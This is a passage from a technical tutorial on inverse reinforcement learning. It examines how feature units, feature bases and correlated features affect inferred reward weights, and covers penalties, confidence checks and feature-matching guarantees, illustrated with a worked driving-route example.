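In the dust example, suppose the prior for a and c is Gaussian with variance 1 and the observer knows that a + 2c = 1.093. The posterior for c has a mean of 0.437 and a standard deviation of 0.447, so the observer would report an 84% probability that the driver dislikes dust. More trips would never change this probability. With the larger unit for dust and the same prior variance, the probability would be 69%.

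A prior that treats every direction as equally likely doesn't favour any feature or sign, but it does depend on the units of the features. For the optimal driver who always takes B, it leaves a uniform distribution over the directions in the cone. The middle direction bisects the cone's angle, so b/a is again 0.76. It would be 0.91 with hills measured in units ten times smaller and 0.55 in units of ten hills, because the prior is uniform over a different set of directions in each case.

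Under the same prior, before seeing any trips, the observer expects an optimal driver to take each route with a probability equal to its cone's share of all directions. For B, this is only 11%, or 2% with the smaller units. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves a related result for unrestricted rewards. If every entry of the reward is uniform between −1 and 1, a common choice in Bayesian IRL, some policies can be more likely than others before any demonstration.

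### An experiment with mixed features

Neu and Szepesvári tested whether a change of basis harms learning. They used 10-by-10 grids where each of four moves succeeded 70% of the time. The reward combined five essentially random features, with true weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The algorithms usually received ten optimal trajectories of 100 steps each.

The researchers then multiplied the features by a random invertible matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The true reward stayed in the span of the features, so an algorithm that depended only on the span would have performed as before. They measured the squared difference between the expert's action probabilities and the learned policy's, weighted by how often the expert visited each state. The table gives the mean errors, with deviations in brackets.

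| Method | Original features | Transformed features |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradients | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) |
| Gradients with adaptive steps (RPROP) | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) |
| Plain gradients | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) |
| Maximum margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) |

The mean error of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm rises from 0.047 to 0.070 after the features are mixed. This increase is small compared with the deviation of 0.148 before mixing, a spread that suggests a few runs had already gone very badly. If each row averages 25 runs and the deviations describe the spread between runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.030, so the table alone isn't enough to conclude that mixing the features harmed the max-margin algorithm. Under the same assumptions, the increase for plain gradients, from 0.001 to 0.026, is about five standard errors.

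The entry for natural gradients is also odd, because the method should be insensitive to the basis, yet its error fell from 0.0051 to zero. Either the two rows differ in more than their features, or the finite, hand-tuned steps made the method depend on the basis.

Neu and Szepesvári base their conclusion mainly on a figure showing results with transformed features, with each curve averaged over 25 random matrices. They report that the max-margin algorithm "suffers badly", that natural gradients and RPROP are little affected, and that plain gradients slow down but eventually find good solutions. These results support their ranking of the methods with transformed features. But the max-margin algorithm also had the highest mean error with the original features, so its poor ranking doesn't show that the transformation was responsible.

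They also give a theoretical reason to expect harm. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stops when its feature expectations are within a set tolerance of the expert's, but how much value can be lost within that tolerance depends on the scale of the features. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, the expert's feature expectations are (0, 1) and the learner's are (−0.01, 1). If the true weights are equal, the learner achieves 99% of the expert's value. If the true weights are 1000 and 1, the expert scores 1 and the learner scores −9.

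### Standardizing the features

The most common remedy is to standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A duration then has the same values whether it was measured in minutes or seconds.

However, standardization is one of several ways to put features on a common scale. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) compares it with dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. On four real datasets, lasso selected different features under the two methods. In one dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardization all had coefficients of zero under the other method. Larsson and Wallin conclude that normalization is part of the model, not just a step in preparing the data.

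The choice matters particularly for features that are rarely present, like a toll or ice. Suppose a feature equals 1 in a share q of n rows and 0 in the others. For ridge regression with uncorrelated features and no noise, Larsson and Wallin's formula multiplies the true coefficient by

nq(1 − q) / [nq(1 − q) + λ],

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With 100 rows and λ = 10, the estimate keeps 71% of the coefficient if the feature is present in half the rows, but only 9% if it is present in one row. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the factor n/(n + λ), or 91%, for both. Lasso requires dividing by the variance instead. These corrections increase the variance of the estimates, since the penalty no longer holds back the coefficients of features with little data. The formulas describe regression, not IRL, but a penalty on reward weights presents the same choice.

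In IRL, the analyst must also choose which rows to use for the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviations are 1.70 for gravel and 2.05 for hills if the three routes count equally, and 1.28 and 1.30 if each route counts in proportion to how often the soft-optimal driver takes it. With a uniform prior over directions, the central b/a for a driver who always takes B is 0.73 under the first scaling and 0.76 under the second. The optimal driver's trips can't be used for scaling, because both features are constant on them and so have zero standard deviation.

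Standardization also doesn't solve the problem of mixed features, because it adjusts each column separately and can't undo a transformation that adds gravel to hills. When only A and B are open, ridge on standardized features still implies that the driver enjoys hills if the columns are gravel and hills, but dislikes them if the columns are gravel and the discomfort score.

### Penalizing the reward instead of the weights

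Since the basis affects the weights but not the rewards, a penalty on the reward function gives the same answer in every basis. The penalty can be, for example, the sum of squared rewards, ‖Φw‖², or the variance of the reward, wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The table shows the estimated (a, b) when only A and B are open, with the standard deviations and the variance computed over all three routes.

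| Quantity minimized | Columns are gravel and hills | Columns are gravel and score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the weights | (0.289, −0.193) | (0.501, 0.125) |
| Squared length after standardizing | (0.320, −0.146) | (0.689, 0.407) |
| Variance of the reward | (0.716, 0.447) | (0.716, 0.447) |

The variance penalty gives a consistent answer, but the trips don't support that answer either. The trips determine the difference in reward between A and B. The variance is then smallest when C's reward is exactly halfway between theirs, so the penalty favors weights that put it there. But for the driver with weights (1.093, 1.013), C is the worst route.

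The analyst must again choose the rows. If the variance is computed over only A and B, every weight vector that fits the trips has the same variance, so the penalty does not narrow the choice. If it is computed over a larger map, the estimate depends on which roads the analyst listed and how much each one counts.

Penalizing squared rewards also has the drawback of favoring rewards near zero. With all three routes open, the driver's rewards average −4.185. If the features include the fixed fee, the penalty is smallest when the weight on the fee is +4.185, which cancels the average but makes the driver appear to like paying the fee. Penalizing the variance instead leaves this weight undetermined, because the fee adds the same constant to every reward.

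In longer problems, a penalty on squared rewards also chooses among shaping terms. The two-state agent with weights (1, −1, 0) on being in state 1, switching and arriving in state 1 has one unidentified direction. Minimizing the sum of squared rewards over its four state-action pairs gives weights (0.45, −1, 0.49). These weights define a different reward with the same policy, so the agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer them. The normalization in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also applies to the reward function, so it too is unaffected by the choice of basis and relies on assumptions from outside the data.

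### Natural gradients

Even without a penalty, an algorithm that improves the weights in small steps can depend on the basis, because the plain gradient is the direction that improves the fit fastest for a given size of change in the weights. A natural gradient instead measures each step by how much it changes the policy. Neu and Szepesvári note that the sequence of policies is then the same for every equivalent set of parameters, provided the steps are infinitely small.

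This invariance doesn't extend to the weights. In *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022) study models where different parameter changes have the same effect, as with duplicate features. They prove that reparametrizing such a model doesn't alter the natural gradient's effect on it, but can alter the direction in which the parameters move. This is because the usual calculation takes the shortest of the equivalent steps, and which step is shortest depends on the coordinates.

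In the gravel and dust example, a natural-gradient method that starts from zero weights always moves in the direction (1, 2). It ends at the ridge solution, (0.219, 0.437), even without a penalty. If dust is measured in the larger units, it ends at (0.874, 0.437).

Van Oostrum and colleagues argue that only the effect on the model matters, since that determines performance. This is sound when the aim is to reproduce the policy that the observer saw, but not when the observer wants to use the reward elsewhere. With only A and B open, the method reaches the same policy in both bases, but the reward weights are (0.289, −0.193) with hills and (0.501, 0.125) with the discomfort score. These are different rewards, and they assign different values to C.

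### Averaging over every reward that fits

Another way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to average over all the rewards that explain the expert's behavior. Lazzati and Metelli show that a policy that minimizes the average loss over a set of rewards is also optimal for the average reward, or centroid. But the full set is unbounded, so they need a rule for bounding it.

Lazzati and Metelli's rule limits the value of each state and how far each action falls short of the best one, instead of limiting the reward entries. Under the resulting uniform prior, every deterministic policy is equally likely for an optimal expert. They prove the same for soft-optimal experts if no action's probability is too small. The limits depend on the environment and the model of the expert. They present the prior as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about how real experts acquire their rewards.

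For unrestricted rewards, an optimal expert's centroid gives 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there, up to scale and an added constant. In the route example, the shortfalls of A and C each range evenly from zero to the same limit, so their averages are equal. For a soft-optimal expert who can reach every state, the centroid of unrestricted rewards is ln π(a|s).

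Equal probability for every policy is a weaker reason to choose a prior than it appears. Once the observer knows the expert's full policy, the centroid depends only on how the prior spreads its weight over the rewards that explain that policy. Other limits could also make the policies equally likely but give a different centroid.

The simple formula also discards the information in the features. A reward of 1 for taking B can't be used to value a new road by its gravel or hills. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroids in 10-by-10 grids where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before, in the demonstrations. The resulting policies favored repeating the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited.

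An analyst who wants to keep the linear assumption can instead average within the reward span, for example over all the weights that make B best and under which neither A nor C falls short of B by more than a fixed amount. The average of these weights has b/a = 0.8, whatever the units or basis, because changing the basis multiplies every volume by the same constant and so a uniform distribution over this set stays uniform. Like the variance penalty, the average still depends on the list of alternatives. Adding route E, which every driver with weights in the cone would reject, lowers the ratio to 0.77.

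### What sparsity assumes

Lasso is popular partly because it sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes the reward easier to read. An analyst who treats those zeros as facts about the driver must assume that the driver cares about few things and that the chosen features are those things. A driver with weights (1, 1) on gravel and hills needs two non-zero weights in the original basis but only one in the basis that includes the discomfort score. A driver who minds only hills needs one in the original basis and two in the new one. Calling either driver simpler therefore requires a reason to prefer one basis.

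Other kinds of sparsity don't depend on the basis. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards that change over time, in problems with a fixed number of steps. One of its priors assumes that the reward rarely changes, and whether a reward changes between steps doesn't depend on the features that describe it. The paper's algorithm for this prior works backwards from the last step, extending each interval until no constant reward can explain the policy within it. It provably finds an explanation with the fewest changes.

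The algorithm was tested on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps, five true switches and ten random rewards. It found all five switches from the exact policy and from eight million trajectories. With one million trajectories it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. When data are scarce, a preference for few switches therefore makes the reward look more stable than it is.

Under the paper's other prior, the rewards at all time steps are combinations of a few unknown features. The smallest number of features that can produce these rewards is the rank of a matrix with one column of rewards per time step, and a change of basis does not affect this rank. Minimizing the rank is hard, so the researchers minimize the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. This can recover only the span of the features, because any invertible mixture of them works equally well. The researchers aligned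 the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, so the close match in their plots is better evidence for the span than for the individual features.

Neither prior helps when the reward stays the same throughout, because such a reward has no switches and a rank of at most one whether the driver dislikes gravel, dust or both.

### Choosing features before fitting

An analyst can also try to choose the basis before estimating any weights. Qu and colleagues choose among candidate sets of features by adding a penalty for complexity to the fitting error. Their bound on the complexity of a linear reward is proportional to the sum of the features' largest values, divided by the square root of the number of trajectories, so it depends on the features' units. Over the three routes, gravel in minutes and hills gives a sum of 4 + 5 = 9, while gravel in seconds and hills gives 240 +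 5 = 245. Because Qu and colleagues require the weights to sum to one, the set with seconds allows much larger rewards, but an analyst who compares the two sets is partly choosing between units of time.

Shi and Knox use causes instead of numerical size to remove redundant features. They draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it affects, and give each variable a cost, such as the cost of measuring it. A variable counts as covered if the analyst selects it or if all its direct causes are covered. For example, if gravel is the only cause of dust, selecting gravel covers both. A maximum-flow algorithm then finds the selection with the lowest total cost that covers every variable the analyst cares about.

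Dropping dust gives gravel the whole weight of 1.093, which does no harm as long as every minute on gravel brings two units of dust. The damp forest track has two minutes of gravel but only one unit of dust. Its reward from gravel alone would be −2.19, but a driver who minded only dust would value it at −0.55. Shi and Knox's rule would catch this error if the analyst had drawn dampness as another cause of dust, because selecting gravel would then no longer cover dust.

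## Correlated features and a limited number of demonstrations

Dampness breaks the fixed ratio between gravel and dust, so a driver who sometimes uses damp roads would eventually reveal a separate weight for each, though that could take a million trips. When the observer knows the driver's choice frequencies exactly, a direction of the weights is either determined or undetermined. With a finite record, some directions are barely determined even though the exact frequencies would determine them. This often happens because two features rise and fall together without being duplicates.

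### The likelihood, its slope and its curvature

Let φ(τ) be the feature totals of a trajectory τ. If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, a soft-optimal expert follows τ with probability

P(τ|w) = exp(w·φ(τ)/β) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all possible trajectories. For n independent trips with average feature totals φ̄, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(w) = n[w·φ̄/β − ln Z(w)].

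Differentiating ln Z(w) gives the feature totals that the model expects, E_w[φ], divided by β. The gradient is therefore

∇ℓ = (n/β)(φ̄ − E_w[φ]),

the observed features minus the expected ones. At the best fit the two are equal. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this gradient but print an update that subtracts it from the weights. To raise the likelihood, the update has to add it.

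Gleave and Toyer reach the same condition from another starting point. Among all policies that match the expert's features, they look for the one whose choices are most random. The weights are then the Lagrange multipliers, one for each feature the policy has to match.

Differentiating again gives the curvature:

∇²ℓ = −(n/β²) Cov_w[φ(τ)].

This is the negative of the covariance matrix of the trajectories' feature totals under the model. The log-likelihood therefore never curves upwards, so a fitting algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. If the feature totals hardly vary along some direction, the log-likelihood is nearly flat there, and very different weights fit almost equally well. In large samples, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately (β²/n) Cov_w[φ(τ)]⁻¹, and the square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors.

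### One hundred trips

The soft-optimal driver takes routes A, B and C in 20%, 70% and 10% of trips. The variance is 3.9 − 1.5² = 1.65 for gravel and 5.3 − 1.9² = 1.69 for hills, and their covariance is 1.4 − 1.5 × 1.9 = −1.45. The correlation is −0.87, because the route with the most gravel has no hills and the route with the most hills has no gravel.

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 3.12 and 0.22. The smaller one belongs almost exactly to the direction in which both penalties grow together. With 100 trips at temperature 1, the estimates have these standard errors:

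| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | As a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on gravel, a | 1.093 | 0.157 | 14% |
| Weight on hills, b | 1.013 | 0.155 | 15% |
| Size, with both growing together | 1.49 | 0.213 | 14% |
| Ratio, b/a | 0.927 | 0.071 | 8% |

Perpendicular to the long direction, where one penalty grows as the other shrinks, the standard error is only 0.057. The observer therefore knows the ratio of the weights better than their overall size. Raising both weights by 0.1 changes the log-odds of B against A by 0.1 and of B against C by 0.2. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 changes them by 0.5 and −0.4, which is much easier to detect in the trips.

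With two features, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of each weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). Here the observer needs about four times as many trips as they would if gravel and hills had the same variances but were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.99 would give a factor of about 50, and 0.999 would give about 500. At exactly 1 the features are collinear, and no number of trips is enough. With more features, ρ² becomes the share of one feature's variance that the others can predict, so a feature can have a large factor without being highly correlated with any single one of them.

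When the features are negatively correlated, the observer remains uncertain about the common size of the weights. If the features were positively correlated, the observer would learn the sum of the weights well but not how that sum is divided between them.

A lower correlation doesn't always mean the trips are more informative. If the observer describes the routes by gravel and the discomfort score, the correlation falls to 0.23, but the weight on the score equals b and still has a standard error of 0.155. The score varies less than hills do, which offsets the lower correlation.

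Stronger preferences also make the weights harder to estimate, because a more consistent driver makes fewer of the mistakes that reveal how much they dislike each feature. With weights of (5, 5), the driver takes B on 99.3% of trips, and the formula gives standard errors of 4.3 for gravel and 6.4 for hills.

All these figures assume that the trips are independent. Tran and colleagues warn against confusing several kinds of correlation, including the serial correlation across repeated trips that lasting differences between travellers create. If the driver picks a route each Monday and keeps to it until Friday, 100 trips contain only 20 choices, and the standard error for gravel is 0.35 instead of 0.16.

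### When outcomes are random

If the road is unpredictable, the feature totals vary with both the driver's choices and luck, but only the variation from the driver's choices provides information about the weights. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* isolates this part. For each action, it takes the expected future features after that action and subtracts the expected future features before the driver chose. Summing the covariances of these differences over all steps gives a matrix Σ_act, which replaces the covariance of the trajectory features in the curvature. The total covariance is Σ_act plus a second matrix, Σ_dyn, which covers the variation from randomness in the environment.

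Suppose the gravel on route B lasts either zero or two minutes, with equal probability, and the driver finds out only after setting off. B still averages one minute of gravel, so the driver's choices and the curvature stay the same. But the variance of the recorded gravel rises from 1.65 to 2.35. If the observer fits the weights by matching the recorded averages, the standard errors rise from 0.157 to 0.259 for gravel and from 0.155 to 0.235 for hills.

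The observer can avoid this loss here by ignoring the luck and using B's average gravel for every trip on B. This maximizes the likelihood of the driver's choices. But in longer problems with random outcomes, this likelihood can have local maxima below the global maximum. In a two-step example from *Fast Rates*, the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at one set of weights, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them. Matching the average features doesn't have this problem, so the analyst may have to choose between an estimate that is easy to compute and one that uses the data more efficiently.

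Random outcomes also affect which entropy the model should reward. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of whole trajectories into the entropy of the choices, called causal entropy, and the entropy of the transitions. Rewarding the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition entropy "bonus entropy" and credits Ziebart with removing it in 2010. In the example, the coin toss on B would earn a bonus of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An observer who included this bonus would use it to explain part of the driver's preference for B, and so would infer a weaker dislike of gravel and hills, with weights of (0.60, 0.62) instead of (1.09, 1.01).

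### When the expert never takes an available option

Standard errors are meaningless if the likelihood has no peak. Suppose the toll route D is open for all 100 trips and the driver never takes it. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the toll's weight c is then 100 times the model's probability for D. This is positive for every finite c, so raising c always improves the fit, a problem statisticians call separation.

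A ridge penalty of (λ/2)c² stops c from increasing indefinitely, but the choice of λ then determines the estimate. With a and b held at their fitted values, c is 3.9 for λ = 1, 5.8 for λ = 0.1 and 7.8 for λ = 0.01. The first value is hard to reconcile with the record, because at c = 3.9 the driver would take D on nearly 4% of trips, and the chance of no such trip in 100 would be about 2%.

In general, separation occurs when some change in the weights never makes a chosen option worse relative to an available alternative and makes it better at least once. When outcomes are certain, this means that the average features lie on the boundary of the achievable set. An optimal driver who always takes B is at a corner of the triangle, so the record is always separated. A soft-optimal driver's record can be separated by chance. Over ten trips, the driver in the example has a 43% chance of never taking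 at least one of A and C. If only C is missing, both estimated weights grow without limit while b/a approaches 3/2.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?*, use a similar condition for an optimal expert. At each step, they put the features of all the expert's actions in one set and those of the rejected actions in another. If no hyperplane separates the two sets at any step, they conclude that only a reward of zero explains the expert. As stated, the condition fails because it pools actions from different states. For example, in a one-step problem with a single feature, the expert might choose a value of 1 over 0 in one state and 3 over 2 in another. No cut-off separates {1, 3} from {0, 2}, yet any positive weight explains both choices. The test should use the differences between chosen and rejected actions in the same state.

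### How quickly the error shrinks

A finite-sample bound is an upper limit on the error after a given number of demonstrations. These bounds are easy to misread because "error" may refer to the weights, the reward or the behaviour.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds both the weights and the behaviour, for linear rewards and a method that matches the expert's features. Let Δ be the error in the weights and H the curvature matrix Σ_act/β. Once n is large enough, with high probability,

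ΔᵀHΔ ≤ constant × d*/n,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that shrinks as 1/n². The number d* is the effective dimension. It equals β times the number of features if outcomes are certain and the model is correct, and it is larger if luck adds noise. The same bound, divided by β, applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, which measures how badly the learned policy predicts the expert. If the model is wrong, the bound covers only the excess over the best linear reward. Previous results for excess risk shrank only as 1/√n.

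ΔᵀHΔ weights the error by H, so a given error adds little to it along a direction with little curvature. In the route example, its expected value after 100 trips is about 2/100. The two directions contribute 0.01 each, although the squared error is 14 times larger along the one where both penalties grow together. Dividing a bound on ΔᵀHΔ by the smallest eigenvalue of H gives a bound on the ordinary squared error, but this bound becomes useless as that eigenvalue approaches zero. The expected divergence in behaviour is about 0.01, and in this large-sample approximation it would be the same for any correlation short of exactly ±1. The fitted policy can therefore predict behaviour very well even when the estimated weights are too inaccurate to be of much use.

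The paper also proves that no estimator can do better than order βd/n when outcomes are certain, where d is the number of features. So the bound has the right rate, but its constants are too loose for planning. With the route example's values, the proof gives a guarantee at 95% confidence only from about 27,500 trips. This number grows as the smallest eigenvalue falls, so the guarantee can require more trips when features are correlated, even where the correlation doesn't change its leading term.

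Lazzati and colleagues bound the error in estimating the set of rewards that fit an optimal expert's behavior. They compare two rewards by their expected absolute difference under the policy that makes it largest. They prove that the number of expert samples must grow in proportion to the number of states, even if the transitions and the reward are both linear in known features and the observer can ask for the expert's action in any state. This is because the expert's action in any unsampled state could rule out more rewards. If the observer already knows the expert's policy, the number of exploratory episodes needed depends on the number of features and the horizon instead.

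Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, measures how compatible a given reward is with the expert's behaviour, instead of trying to recover every compatible reward. In their linear setting, the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. An analyst can use this measure to check a particular weight vector, but it doesn't narrow the possible weights down to a single vector.

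Preference data lead to a bound much like the one for soft-optimal demonstrations. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) fits a linear reward to people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Its bound concerns the weights, with the error measured by

Δᵀ(Σ_D + λI)Δ,

where Σ_D comes from the differences in features between the compared trajectories and I is the identity matrix. Adding λI makes the matrix invertible even if the comparisons never test some direction. But an error of size one in such a direction counts for only λ. If λ is 0.001, a weight can be wrong by 3 and add just 0.009 to the total.

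### Checks on a fitted model

The analyst can compute the curvature matrix and look at its smallest eigenvalues. *Fast Rates* proves that the unidentified directions are exactly those with an eigenvalue of zero, and that they are the same at every weight vector, so the analyst can find them before fitting the weights. The small positive eigenvalues change with the weights, so the analyst has to check them at the fitted weights.

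The corresponding eigenvectors are often more informative than the eigenvalues, because they show which combination of weights the data can't determine. Eigenvalues also depend on the units. Measuring hills in units ten times smaller raises the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from 14 to about 420, although the trips contain the same information. Standardizing the features first removes this dependence on units.

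*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses curvature to construct ellipsoidal confidence sets around the estimated weights. For the 100 trips, the 95% ellipse extends 0.52 from its centre along its long axis and 0.14 along its short axis. The paper sums the curvature matrices of several environments. Because none of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, a direction stays undetermined only if every environment leaves it undetermined.

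**Profile likelihoods.** An ellipse is a poor description of a likelihood that flattens out on one side. To draw a profile, the analyst fixes one weight at a series of values, refits the others each time and records the best log-likelihood. The values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95% interval. For gravel, this interval is 0.79 to 1.41, almost the same as the 0.79 to 1.40 from the standard error. For the toll that the driver never pays, the profile keeps rising towards a limit. The interval starts at about 4.6 and has no upper end, because the trips don't limit how large the weight could be.

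In the bootstrap, the analyst draws trips at random from the record, with replacement, and refits the weights to each new sample. *Toward Optimal Statistical Inference in Noisy Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to turn refitted values into an interval, though its intervals are for the settings of a controller. One uses the quantiles of the refitted values, and the other uses their covariance and assumes a normal distribution.

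The choice between quantiles and the covariance matters near separation. If the record has only three trips on C out of 100, about 5% of the resamples have none, and the weights fitted to them are infinite. A 95% interval from the quantiles then has no upper end for some weights. The covariance would depend mostly on where the solver happened to stop in those few resamples.

The bootstrap can also give false confidence, because it measures how stable the penalized estimate is rather than how much information the trips contain about tolls. If the record has no trips on D, neither does any resample. If the observer fits a and b first, then c with λ = 1, and repeats this for each resample, the values of c would have a standard deviation of only about 0.17, giving an interval from roughly 3.5 to 4.2. That interval lies entirely below the one from the profile likelihood.

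Computing time can also be an obstacle. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the standard way to fit cost weights to human arm movements repeatedly solves a control problem and often takes several days. At that rate, fitting the weights to 200 resamples would take years on one machine. The paper uses a faster algorithm and lets the weights change during the movement.

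Resampling matters more when the weights can vary over the movement, because each stretch has its own weights and less data to determine them. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a weight on acceleration that is high at the start and end of a reach and lower in the middle. Another goal of the paper is a single cost that fits different people and starting postures. Refitting the weights to resampled people, rather than to resampled individual reaches, would test whether the acceleration pattern depends on a few people, since reaches by the same person are not independent.

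A Bayesian analyst can compare the posterior for each weight with its prior. If the two have almost the same width, the demonstrations added little information about that weight. A narrower posterior doesn't necessarily mean that the data determine the weight, because they may have ruled out values on only one side. For the unpaid toll, with a and b held fixed, a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 gives c a posterior mean of about 12. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the mean to about 20. Refitting under a second prior therefore shows how much the estimate depends on the prior, which the posterior's width alone may not show.

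### What ridge gives up

A ridge penalty reduces the spread of the estimates by shrinking them towards zero, most strongly in the directions where the data are least informative. At temperature 1, it keeps roughly ne/(ne + λ) of the weights' component along a direction with eigenvalue e. For n = 100 trips and λ = 10, it keeps 69% in the direction where both penalties grow together and 97% in the perpendicular direction.

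The exact solution is (0.780, 0.717) instead of (1.093, 1.013). The ratio b/a hardly changes, from 0.927 to 0.919, but the size falls by 29%. Along the long direction, the standard error drops from 0.21 to about 0.13, but the estimate is too small by 0.43. At temperature 1, the shrunken weights predict B on only 60% of trips. A penalty of λ = 1 would lower the size by about 4% and the standard error by about 8%, so it would make little difference with this many trips. With ten trips, the unpenalized weights are often infinite, so a penalty is much easier to justify.

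The shrinkage also depends on how many recorded trips each driver has. Suppose a second driver has the same choice frequencies but only 20 recorded trips. With λ = 10, that driver's estimated weights are (0.377, 0.358), half the size of the first driver's. An analyst comparing the two might conclude that the second driver cares less about the roads or chooses more randomly. Applying the penalty to the average log-likelihood per trip removes this difference, but then the shrinkage doesn't decrease as the observer collects more trips.

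Analysts often choose λ by checking predictions on held-out trips. This is a good rule for predicting behaviour but is less useful for interpreting weights, because a large error in a flat direction barely affects the predictions.

Another option is to drop features. Baimukashev and colleagues start with all the quadratic polynomials of a system's state and keep those whose totals over each expert trajectory best predict its probability. They estimate these probabilities from how often the expert visits similar states. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, a policy trained on the selected features averaged 455 over ten test runs. A policy trained on all the features averaged 115, and one trained on the true reward averaged 500. On the other two tasks, a pendulum and a two-link arm, selection made almost no difference.

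Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations caused the failure on CartPole, but the experiment doesn't isolate either. Their method scores each feature separately. Two nearly identical features would both score well and both be kept, so the demonstrations could still leave some weights in the selected set undetermined.

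## Matching the expert's features without knowing the weights

An analyst who only wants a robot to drive as well as a human expert may not need to determine the expert's reward weights. Abbeel and Ng's method instead matches the expert's feature expectations, and its guarantee holds whatever the weights are.

### Why matching is enough

Abbeel and Ng's argument starts from two premises. The expert's reward is w·φ for some unknown weight vector w, and the robot has a policy π whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Since the value of any policy is w·μ, the gap between the two values satisfies

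|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε‖w‖.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The bound therefore depends on the length of w but not on its direction. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one, so the length of w is at most one and the gap is at most ε.

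The argument doesn't require the expert to be optimal or the observer to know the temperature. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still uses it to conclude that matching the expert's features is sufficient, even if the weights are not recovered.

In the route example, the soft-optimal driver averages 1.5 minutes of gravel and 1.9 hills per trip, so the driver's average reward is −1.5a − 1.9b per trip. Suppose a new road has exactly 1.5 minutes of gravel and 1.9 hills. A robot that always takes this road earns the same average reward as the driver for every a and b, although it never takes the driver's routes.

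Ziebart and colleagues add that matching is necessary, because a robot whose features differ from the driver's does worse than the driver under some weights. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, show that the robot's largest shortfall over all weight vectors of length at most one equals the distance between the two sets of features. An observer who knows nothing about the weights, not even their signs, therefore can't improve on exact matching in the worst case.

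### Finding a matching policy

Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms, max-margin and projection, both search for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. In each round, the projection algorithm chooses weights that point from its reference point towards the expert's feature expectations, computes an optimal policy for those weights, and moves the reference point closer to the expert's feature expectations. It stops when the two are at most ε apart.

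The reference point always corresponds to a mixture of the policies found so far. If it moves a quarter of the way towards the newest policy's features, that policy gets a probability of 25% and each earlier policy keeps three quarters of its previous probability.

The table shows four rounds of the method, starting from route A. The goal is to match the driver's feature values, (1.5, 1.9). The penalties (a, b) are the weights with their signs reversed.

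| Round | Penalties (a, b) | Best route | New mixture of A / B / C | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.50, −1.90) | C | 52% / 0% / 48% | 0.765 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.48) | B | 20% / 62% / 18% | 0.257 |
| 3 | (−0.08, 0.24) | A | 25% / 58% / 17% | 0.134 |
| 4 | (0.09, 0.10) | B | 21% / 64% / 14% | 0.103 |

The mixture approaches the driver's 20%, 70% and 10%, but the penalties don't approach the driver's 1.093 and 1.013. In the first round they fit someone who enjoys hills, and in the third someone who enjoys gravel, because they only give the direction from the current mixture to the target. After four rounds, the mixture is worth −3.667 at the driver's true weights, and the driver's own choices are worth −3.564. The gap of 0.103 is within the 0.153 that the inequality allows.

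For d features with values between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that both algorithms stop after a number of rounds of order

d / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(d / ((1 − γ)ε)).

If the observer estimates μ_E from m recorded trajectories, the robot's value falls short of the expert's by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

m ≥ 2d / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2d/δ).

With 64 features, 95% confidence and an allowed shortfall of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, this requires about 100,000 trajectories.

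Syed and Schapire later reduced both numbers in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. The number of rounds their method needs grows with ln d instead of d ln d. Their bound on the number of trajectories also grows only with ln d, and they believe the same analysis applies to the projection method.

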